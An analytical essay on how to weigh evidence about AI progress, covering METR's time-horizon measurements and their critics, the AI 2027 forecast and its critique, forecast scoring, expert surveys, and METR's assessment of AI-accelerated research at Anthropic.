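recorded doublings = true doublings + log₂(c₂ / c₁)

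If the two errors are equal, the last term is zero and the doubling time is correct. If c₂ is larger than c₁, METR records too many doublings, and AI is progressing more slowly than the graph shows. If c₂ is smaller, AI is progressing faster than the graph shows.

Witkin argues that c₂ is larger. He reasons that everyone needs some minimum time for a very short task, but an expert might finish a long task far sooner than an engineer from another specialty. METR's engineers often lacked the relevant expertise, so the times for long tasks would be the most inflated.

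Witkin's claim that inflation grows with task length is plausible, but some of the evidence he quotes counts against it. METR found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that time doesn't count as part of the task, the recorded times are 1.3 to 4 times as long as they should be. Reading instructions takes up a much smaller share of a ten-hour task, so this error would be largest for short tasks and would hide some of AI's progress. The finding does support the claim Witkin uses it for, that the recorded times are inflated.

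ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allowed for small numbers of attempts, for failures, and for tasks whose times researchers had only estimated, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. This is good evidence that random error in the timings does not produce the trend, and it answers the complaint about having only three timings per task, but only for the slope. AI wrote nearly all the code for the analysis, which is public, so others can check it.

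The reanalysis could not settle whether the errors grow with task length. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on whether stronger engineers got the harder tasks. If they did, they would have finished the long tasks sooner than typical engineers, making c₂ smaller than c₁. AI would then have progressed faster than the graph shows, which is the opposite of what Witkin expects. No one can tell from the existing timings how quickly a specialist would have done a task that no specialist attempted.

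We can still estimate how much the kind of error Witkin alleges would matter. If times are five times too long for the shortest tasks and 18 times too long for the longest, the two ends of the range in METR's comparison with its maintainers, the error adds about 1.8 false doublings (log₂(18 / 5)). The tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Removing the 1.8 false doublings lengthens a doubling time of seven months to about eight. METR's January list makes the same general point, that an error which grows with task length would not affect the doubling time much over such a wide range.

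The same error matters far more over a short period. According to Lee, the best time horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. If 1.8 of those doublings were false, the true doubling time would be about six months, and most of the apparent speed-up since 2024 would disappear. That error is hypothetical, but Tom Cunningham of METR has raised the same worry. He pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in researchers' estimates could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025. METR added still longer tasks in November 2026, which makes it harder to avoid relying on estimates.

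The published solutions Witkin pointed out could also affect the slope. He matched 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the first version to METR's records. Eleven of the 35 had published solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no published solutions. Models may have learned the published solutions in training. This would mainly raise the level if it helped old and new models equally, but it would make progress look too fast if it helped newer models more.

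METR checked whether memorised answers had inflated the results by removing all the public tasks, which made up about 15% of the enlarged collection. For most models the 50% time horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10%, and sometimes it went up, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced nearly all of that drop to the five long AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR noted that Opus 4.6 does especially well on this type of task generally. With the lower figure, the doubling time between o1 and Opus 4.6 would be about 4.1 months instead of 3.4, assuming o1's time horizon stayed the same. Memorised answers therefore can't explain the whole trend, although a handful of tasks can noticeably change its most recent part.

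*How to game the METR plot* discusses the same weakness, pointing out that the graph then had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Solving one or two more of them would lengthen a model's time horizon significantly. The Decoder then wrongly reported that the whole test covered only 14 samples, when it had more than ten times as many tasks. Having so few tasks in the one-to-four-hour range makes comparisons between two successive models unreliable. It affects a trend across dozens of models released over several years much less, because one model's luck on a few tasks moves the line only a little.

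METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. Its new task collection of January 2026 shortened the doubling time since 2024 by 18%, making progress look faster. That was a bigger change than any ErnestScribbler got by varying the human times. The long-run doubling time has so far held up in every test of the human times, but the more recent doubling time depends on a small number of long tasks.

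### Work unlike the test tasks

Even if METR measured performance on software tasks correctly, we might learn little from it about other work. METR's original paper listed ways in which its tasks were easier than real work. A computer can score them, a single mistake rarely does much harm, and nobody else changes the situation while the model is working. METR also rated tasks for "messiness", meaning how closely they resemble hard real-world work in such respects. No model passed more than 30% of the messiest half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. This criticism concerns how useful the models were, since success rates on one set of tasks don't by themselves show how quickly models are improving.

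METR's January list reports large differences between kinds of work. Time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must look at a screen and operate a computer, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If these skills improved at the same rate as programming, doubling every seven months, they would lag behind it by about three to four years. The list's author put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. OpenAI found no relationship between the price of a freelance programming task and a model's chance of completing it, even though expensive tasks should usually take longer. The list's author could not explain this result.

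In 2025, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care that had gone into METR's tasks, but called it a "flawed premise" to measure a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can do. Fithian's later finding that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI supports part of this objection. METR's downward-sloping curves show that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but difficulty for a model doesn't rise evenly with human time.

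Marcus also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Responding to METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours, he wrote that there is "plenty of headroom" if one demands 80%, and more if one demands 95%. Naam notes that the model's 80% time horizon was about four hours. That is two doublings shorter, which matters a great deal to somebody deciding what to delegate to the model, but it delays a trend with a four-month doubling time by only eight months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the graph, reports that the 50% and 80% time horizons follow similar trends.

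Nobody can yet draw the graph for 99% success. According to METR's list, that would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, and almost none could be faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would pass only 98%, and METR would have to give every model a 99% time horizon of zero. Yet some jobs aren't worth handing to AI below a 98% success rate, because failures are costly or hard to notice. The graph doesn't measure performance at that level, so it cannot support a forecast that AI will soon take over such jobs.

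METR's update of November 2026 is partly a response to these criticisms, since it includes tasks that call for judgment. On these tasks, models designed no useful tests of AI and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a reason to expect this. AI companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, but is harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that the models did poorly on them.

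These results are direct evidence that skill at checkable tasks does not carry over fully to judgment, not just evidence of a flaw in the measurement. Together with the much shorter tasks that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI and Google, they count against reading the time horizon as the length of job one can give to AI. They don't show how quickly judgment is improving. To measure that, METR would need to repeat the same tasks with later models.

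### Extending the line

METR's original forecast needed only a rough estimate of how long AI's time horizons were. If every estimate were ten times too long, AI would actually reach any given time horizon 3.3 doublings later than the graph suggests, or just under two years later at seven months per doubling. METR could therefore allow for a tenfold error and still predict that AI would do tasks lasting days or weeks in under a decade.

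A forecast is much more sensitive to the doubling time. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and reaching 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work, would take 3.8 doublings. AI would reach that level in the spring of 2028 if each doubling took seven months, or in the spring of 2027 if each took 3.6 months. METR's original trend line reached it only in 2030. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the trend, as METR then measured it, was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That argument depended on the slower doubling time, so the recent speed-up weakens it, if it is real.

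A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning challenged the exponential shape itself by fitting a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to time-horizon data. Such a curve rises like an exponential at first and then levels off. If E is the value an exponential would have reached and L is the ceiling, the simplest S-curve with the same beginning gives

E / (1 + E / L)

The S-curve is only 9% below the exponential when the exponential has reached a tenth of the ceiling, and half as high as the exponential when the exponential reaches the ceiling. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so for most of the rise, a single model's result would not be enough to distinguish the two curves.

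If both curves fit the past about equally well, the data so far give little reason to prefer the exponential forecast. But the S-curve is also a claim that could be false, since it predicts shorter time horizons for later models than the exponential does. Proponents of either curve need to explain why they do or don't expect a ceiling. In its November update, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, including on longer tasks than before. This is evidence against any S-curve that should have visibly flattened by then, but not against one that flattens later.

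The line could also bend upwards. METR's list includes an argument that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The AI 2027 group's timeline model is highly sensitive to how this happens, but there is little data on it. Very long time horizons also lack a clear meaning. Most projects that last months involve other people, but all of METR's tasks at the time were self-contained. An AI with a three-year time horizon might be able to replace a worker who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone, and METR's tasks could not show which.

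### Should the graph change anyone's mind?

Witkin concluded that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's test and that the right response is to "cut one's losses and move on". In terms of probability, he gives the graph a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it should change nobody's beliefs. A commenter at Transformer replied that the graph "clearly" contains information, so "the correct amount to update is not zero". The commenter thought the useful question was how far that information applies to other claims.

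The commenter is right about the claim that AI models are getting better at longer software tasks. METR uses the same human times for every model it tests on a given set of tasks, so bad timings cannot make newer models pass more of them. If the recorded times had nothing to do with difficulty, models would fail short tasks as often as long ones, and METR could not estimate a time horizon. The steady rise in time horizons would be very surprising if AI were not improving at these tasks. Witkin thought that the errors were probably compounding in unpredictable ways, and nobody could rule that out from what METR had first published. Later tests by METR and ErnestScribbler make it unlikely that the errors compounded badly enough to distort the estimate of the long-run doubling time.

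Witkin is much closer to being right about the claim he had most in mind, that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Suppose, with invented figures, that steadily rising time horizons were 95% likely if this claim is true and 80% likely if it is false. The second figure is high because AI could easily improve at tidy programming tasks without replacing many people. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2, which raises a probability of 20% only to 23%, far less than the alarm on social media would suggest.

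If time horizons had stayed flat, the likelihood ratio on the same figures would have been 0.05 / 0.2, or 1 to 4, and the probability would have fallen from 20% to 6%. The graph could therefore have counted strongly against the claim but only weakly for it. Someone who ignored the graph entirely, as Witkin recommends, would lose little today but would have missed a slowdown if one had happened.

The commenter also asked critics to turn their objections into testable predictions. Witkin's objection already contains one, that specialists would shorten the recorded times of long tasks by a larger factor than those of short tasks. METR or another group could test this by paying specialists a fixed fee to redo a sample of tasks of each length.

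## How should a forecast be weighed before its date arrives?

METR extended its trend in a straight line and reached month-long tasks in about 2030. Within weeks, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made a bolder forecast, in which the line bends upwards. It describes, month by month, how an American company's AI takes over the company's programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far more capable than any human, by the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, the companies race on and the AI kills everyone; in the other, they slow down in time.

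AI 2027 treats 2027 as the most likely single year, which is different from the median, the date with a 50% chance on either side. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 25% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, but he left the story unchanged because rewriting it would have taken too long.

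Before a forecast's date arrives, a reader can examine its reasoning and compare its early predictions with events. These two checks can lead to different conclusions, as they did for *AI 2027*.

### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The story depends on the arrival of a superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines this as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when it will arrive in two ways.

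The simpler method was to extend METR's trend for 80% success. Jurkovic and Lifland both started from a time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each then chose the time horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years because he thought METR's tasks were much easier than real ones.

They also gave a 45% chance that progress would be superexponential, meaning that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. If T is the length of the first doubling and α is the fraction by which each one shrinks, then

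time for n doublings = T × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half takes about 10 doublings, and reaching ten years takes about 16. The table shows how long these doublings would take for different values of α.

| How much shorter each doubling is than the last (α) | Months to Jurkovic's threshold | Months to Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
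| 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 |

The model shortened these times further, on the assumption that AI would speed up AI research along the way, and added a few months for the superhuman coder to become cheap. A computer repeated the calculation many times, varying the inputs slightly. In half the runs based on Lifland's inputs, the superhuman coder arrived by August 2027.

The second method, which the authors preferred, started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. It then extended the time horizon to a lower threshold and added the authors' estimates of how long AI would need to close the remaining gaps between test problems and real engineering, which totaled about two years.

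### Titotal's objections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both methods. He objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within four years. Titotal found that its value for 2030 was a number with an imaginary part. The authors had given little reason for choosing 10%, and the original model included no uncertainty about that figure. Changing it to 5% delays Lifland's threshold by more than a year, as the table shows.

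The curve also depends little on its starting point. A Reddit user replaced the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. These would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each, but with α at 10% they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months. The example is unfair in one respect, since nobody who thought AI's time horizon was 15 nanoseconds would also expect it to double every few months. But it shows that the date depends mainly on the assumed doubling time and shrinkage, and hardly at all on how capable AI already was. If METR's time horizons were ten times too long, as some of Witkin's evidence might suggest, correcting them would delay Jurkovic's threshold by about five months on this curve.

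Titotal found that judgement had replaced data elsewhere too. The second method fitted an S-curve to AI's scores on RE-Bench, with an assumed ceiling of 2.0, a third above the forecast's estimate for the best humans. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve levelled off near the existing scores and never reached human level. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that such a low ceiling made no sense, because existing solutions already scored much higher. They were right, but this also means that the scores alone could not show when AI would catch up. The simulation did not use the fitted dates anyway. The fit gave an 80% chance of a date between early 2026 and early 2027, whereas Lifland entered a range from September 2025 to January 2031, though he said the fit had informed his choice.

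Titotal also ran the model backwards. The model implied that help from AI had made AI research about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup was between 3% and 30%.

Finally, he showed how little the past data constrained the forecast. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the points almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other reached only a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, but didn't endorse any of them. Their predictions for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from within a year to never.

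### What the authors changed

AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. The implausible result for 2022 came largely from a bug in the code, and fixing it made the median date nine months later. AI Futures Project also withdrew an argument for superexponential growth that actually counted against it, and apologised for a widely publicised graph showing a curve the model had not produced. It reported the effect of all the corrections on the simpler method, using Lifland's inputs. The median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

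These flaws biased the forecast in a known direction, so it could be corrected rather than discarded. The correction should matter more to a reader who trusted the model more. Suppose she thinks the model is 20% likely to be sound, and would otherwise put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 10%. With the model's original output of 55%, her forecast is 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 19%. With the corrected output, it is 14%.

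The forecasters still defend superexponential growth, and now think they should have given it more than a 45% probability. They argue that an AI better than humans at everything would have an infinite time horizon, and that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do. An AI that can manage a thousand-year project should need little extra skill to manage a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may require quite new skills. Titotal doubted this for projects of realistic length, because there are far more tutorials and examples for short jobs than for long ones. Even if the forecasters are right, their arguments imply only that growth will speed up at some point. They don't show when it will speed up, or that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last, and the forecast date depends on both.

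They also called their model the "least bad" available, arguing that the alternative is intuition and that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of building and publishing it. But a model can be better than all its rivals and still give us very little information, if the rivals are poor or the data are too thin for any model. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that titotal aimed his criticism at the few people who react too strongly to AI rather than the many who do nothing. That point concerns how people should act, not the forecast date.

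Titotal's critique gave the authors less reason to change their minds than it gave some of their readers. Kokotajlo explained that the team had written the story and the timeline model side by side, and had used the model mostly to check that 2027 was plausible. The team estimated that the model took about a twentieth of the effort that went into the story. Their belief in short timelines rested largely on other grounds, which the critique did not address. Readers who had been persuaded by the simulations did not have those other grounds.

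### A parameter that moves the date by 22 years

In December 2025 the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when the first Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model still depends on an estimate of how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon become easier. METR pointed out that changing this estimate can move the forecast from 2028 to 2050.

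The years in between needn't be equally likely, but most of the forecast's precision comes from what the forecaster believes about that one figure, and the graph of past time horizons gives her little evidence about it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that the method had "huge weaknesses", since people disagree strongly about this figure and nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

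They therefore added methods that start from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. For uplift, they estimate how quickly the amount above 1 doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, that amount is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, and programmers are five times as fast. This avoids having to choose a time horizon, but it requires good measurements of uplift, and the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI was speeding them up.

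### How the 2025 predictions turned out

The story had also made dozens of predictions that people could check without a model. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared those for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July they raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

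The average covers very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The speed-up of AI research by AI, on which the rest of the scenario depends, was well behind the forecast, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its initial size.

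An earlier check by another writer, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that nearly all the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. Being one month late after six months means that progress ran at about 83% of the predicted pace, so the two results are not far apart. The writer noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The forecasters graded themselves on the harder ones and could have been generous, although they published the spreadsheet.

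The time horizon shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on what counts as the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress was 1.04 times the pace of a typical April 2025 model run that matched the story, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the mistaken public graph. Someone who had seen only that graph would reasonably say the forecast had been too fast.

Even the figure of 1.04 does little to support the model, because a model without the disputed assumption would have scored about as well. After a year, the curve with shrinking doubling times has doubled 2.9 times, and a plain exponential with the same start has doubled 2.7 times. Their time horizons differ by about 20%, far too little to distinguish the curves using METR's measurements. Yet the two curves reach Lifland's threshold three years apart. After two years, if nothing else changed, their time horizons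 would differ by almost a factor of four, and the measurements might begin to show which curve was right.

The model's bugs do not invalidate the grades given to the predictions either. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion however anyone had predicted it, and a prediction published in April 2025 could have turned out wrong whether or not the model behind it was flawed. If people keep making good predictions with a faulty model, that is evidence that they have good judgement, and perhaps that they know when to overrule the model, but it is not evidence for the model's assumptions.

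At 65% of the story's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for that moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both ranges assume that the pace in ordinary times carries over to an intelligence explosion. The grades didn't test that assumption, because no intelligence explosion had begun in 2025.

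### The return to 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later and then earlier again. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030. A Superhuman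 AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, so the change was larger than the dates alone suggest.

The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was already speeding up AI development by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of reaching that factor by November had been less than 4%. If the estimate is right, the speedup came sooner than the model predicted. But a result so unlikely under the model is also evidence against it, and they spend part of the update looking for what went wrong with the model.

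One of their new forecasts nevertheless comes from the same model. They discarded the simulated futures in which research acceleration was too low, and the rest had a median of February 2027. That median depends on the model's least typical runs. It moved later when they also required the runs to match an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use figures from Anthropic or its employees, and a single error in those figures could affect many of the forecasts at once.

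Others who read the same report changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought much of the change in forecasts was people catching up with evidence they should have considered months earlier.

### Scoring a forecaster's record

If the model deserves little weight, the forecasting records of the people who built it may deserve more. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't know its date could have mistaken it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*. The post also says that Lifland ranks first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, an American research institute.

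A general impression of this sort is hard to compare with anyone else's record. For yes-or-no questions, forecasters use a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast whether AI will pass four tests by the end of the year, and it passes the first, second and fourth.

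| Test | Result | Ann's forecast | Ann's penalty | Ben's forecast | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2 | Pass | 70% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | Fail | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 4 | Pass | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.075 | | 0.153 |

The rule rewards honesty. If Ann believes there is a 70% chance of a pass and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she says 100% instead, it rises to 0.3.

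Ann did better, but she gave a higher probability than Ben on every question. In a year of slow progress, Ben might have done better because his probabilities were lower. When one fact, such as the speed of AI progress, decides all four questions, they are closer to one test of skill than to four.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on questions about world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is good evidence against the common claim that predictions of AI progress are mostly hype. It is weaker evidence that company heads are the best forecasters, because people who always predict rapid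 progress will look good after any period of rapid progress.

A track record is also weaker evidence about events unlike those in it. Kokotajlo has said that *AI 2027* felt more speculative to him than his 2021 forecast had, because it continues ordinary trends for only about two years before the intelligence explosion begins.

Parts of a forecast can sometimes be scored before the rest. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a model that estimated when anyone could afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a commenter quoted a later assessment by Alexander. According to that assessment, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over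 five years, 30% compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% to a factor of 243. She had based her estimate mainly on one paper about one task. Flaws in a forecasting model can therefore make progress seem slower than it is, and discovering this one was a reason to expect AI sooner.

### Panels, surveys and platforms

Asking many people reduces the effect of one person's unusual views, but not the effect of a mistake they all share. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for superforecasters and specialists. The superforecasters gave AI an average 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. When the institute scored the short-term questions, the more accurate forecasters turned out to be about as worried about human extinction as the others,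 so accuracy over three years did not help in choosing between the participants' long-term views.

The institute questioned a newer panel in April and May 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition is demanding because it requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but we can't tell by how much, because AI can improve quickly on benchmarks without taking over every occupation as quickly.

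Surveys reach more people but get less thought from each. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. When the question was instead about when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so most of the 69-year gap seems to come from the wording. Quoting only one of the two dates leaves out the best evidence of how unsettled the researchers' opinions are.

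Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let people revise their answers at any time. The median Metaculus date for the first general AI system fell from around the middle of the century in early 2022 to the early 2030s within about a year. The drop shows that people took new evidence into account, but also that the earlier median was a poor guide to what the same community would soon believe. In July 2026 the median was October 2032, compared with August 2028 for a "weakly general" system. The question about the first general system also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so a forecaster could expect a superhuman coder in 2027 and still answer 2032.

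According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how the result of an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody yet knows how well their skill carries over to less familiar kinds of question, let alone one as unfamiliar as whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

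### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes those people a justification that doesn't depend on trusting the forecaster's intuition. An insurer can justify a probability by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from known orbits. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so forecasters have only personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the risk by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and months of discussion hardly brought the two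 groups closer.

Track records cannot determine how much weight a forecast deserves, because scoring rules barely distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If none happens, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, both almost perfect. Yet even if the first forecaster is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters will happen.

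This is a strong argument against relying on any precise figure for extinction. It applies less well to forecasts like the date of a superhuman coder, which depend partly on measurable trends. *AI 2027* made testable predictions about 2025, and some of them failed. The objection still mostly applies to the later part of the story, in which AI rapidly improves itself, because there are no comparable past cases and no accepted theory.

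When titotal gave similar advice, to plan for "extreme uncertainty", AI Futures Project objected that nobody can follow it without some idea of the probabilities. Extreme uncertainty might mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, or it might mean taking seriously the AI researchers who expect it within five. Those two readings call for very different plans. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. But somebody still has to decide how wide the range is, and the same doubts apply to that decision.

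Their argument counts equally against low estimates. If nobody can justify 3%, nobody can justify 0.38% either, and a government that treats the risk as zero relies on a number with no better support.

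## What follows when the key evidence is withheld or points both ways?

METR's report on Anthropic persuaded Kokotajlo and Lifland to move their forecasts back to 2027, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can inspect most of the evidence behind it because Anthropic removed it before publication. OpenAI and Google released their own data, which some readers took as evidence that METR was wrong.

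### What METR found at Anthropic

Four METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Zvi quotes their list of what the company showed them, which includes the test scores of unreleased models, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. The researchers also interviewed about 15 key employees.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified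 tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but called that estimate very uncertain and thought other causes had mattered a great deal in late 2025. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months.

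The public can see the estimate for the index and its confidence interval. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report.

### METR as a witness

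We can't examine the redacted evidence, but we know that METR did and that it reached a certain conclusion. How much this should change our minds depends on METR's competence, its independence and its freedom to disagree with Anthropic.

METR's testimony about the bottlenecks deserves less weight than its testimony about the index. METR had unusually good access and worked closely with the two Anthropic employees it believed knew most about measuring the acceleration. But it said that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow", as The Indian Express reported, and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

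METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. It disclosed that one of the report's authors had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Its new rules would require someone in that position to withdraw from the work. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. Critics say it can do such work only if the companies cooperate. A METR employee told Mother Jones that the group tries to limit these pressures by refusing the companies' money and being open about its terms of access.

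These complaints weaken METR's testimony somewhat, but they are not evidence that progress at Anthropic hasn't sped up. It's also unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, and Cotra thinks the finding means Anthropic has already crossed a danger threshold in its own safety policy.

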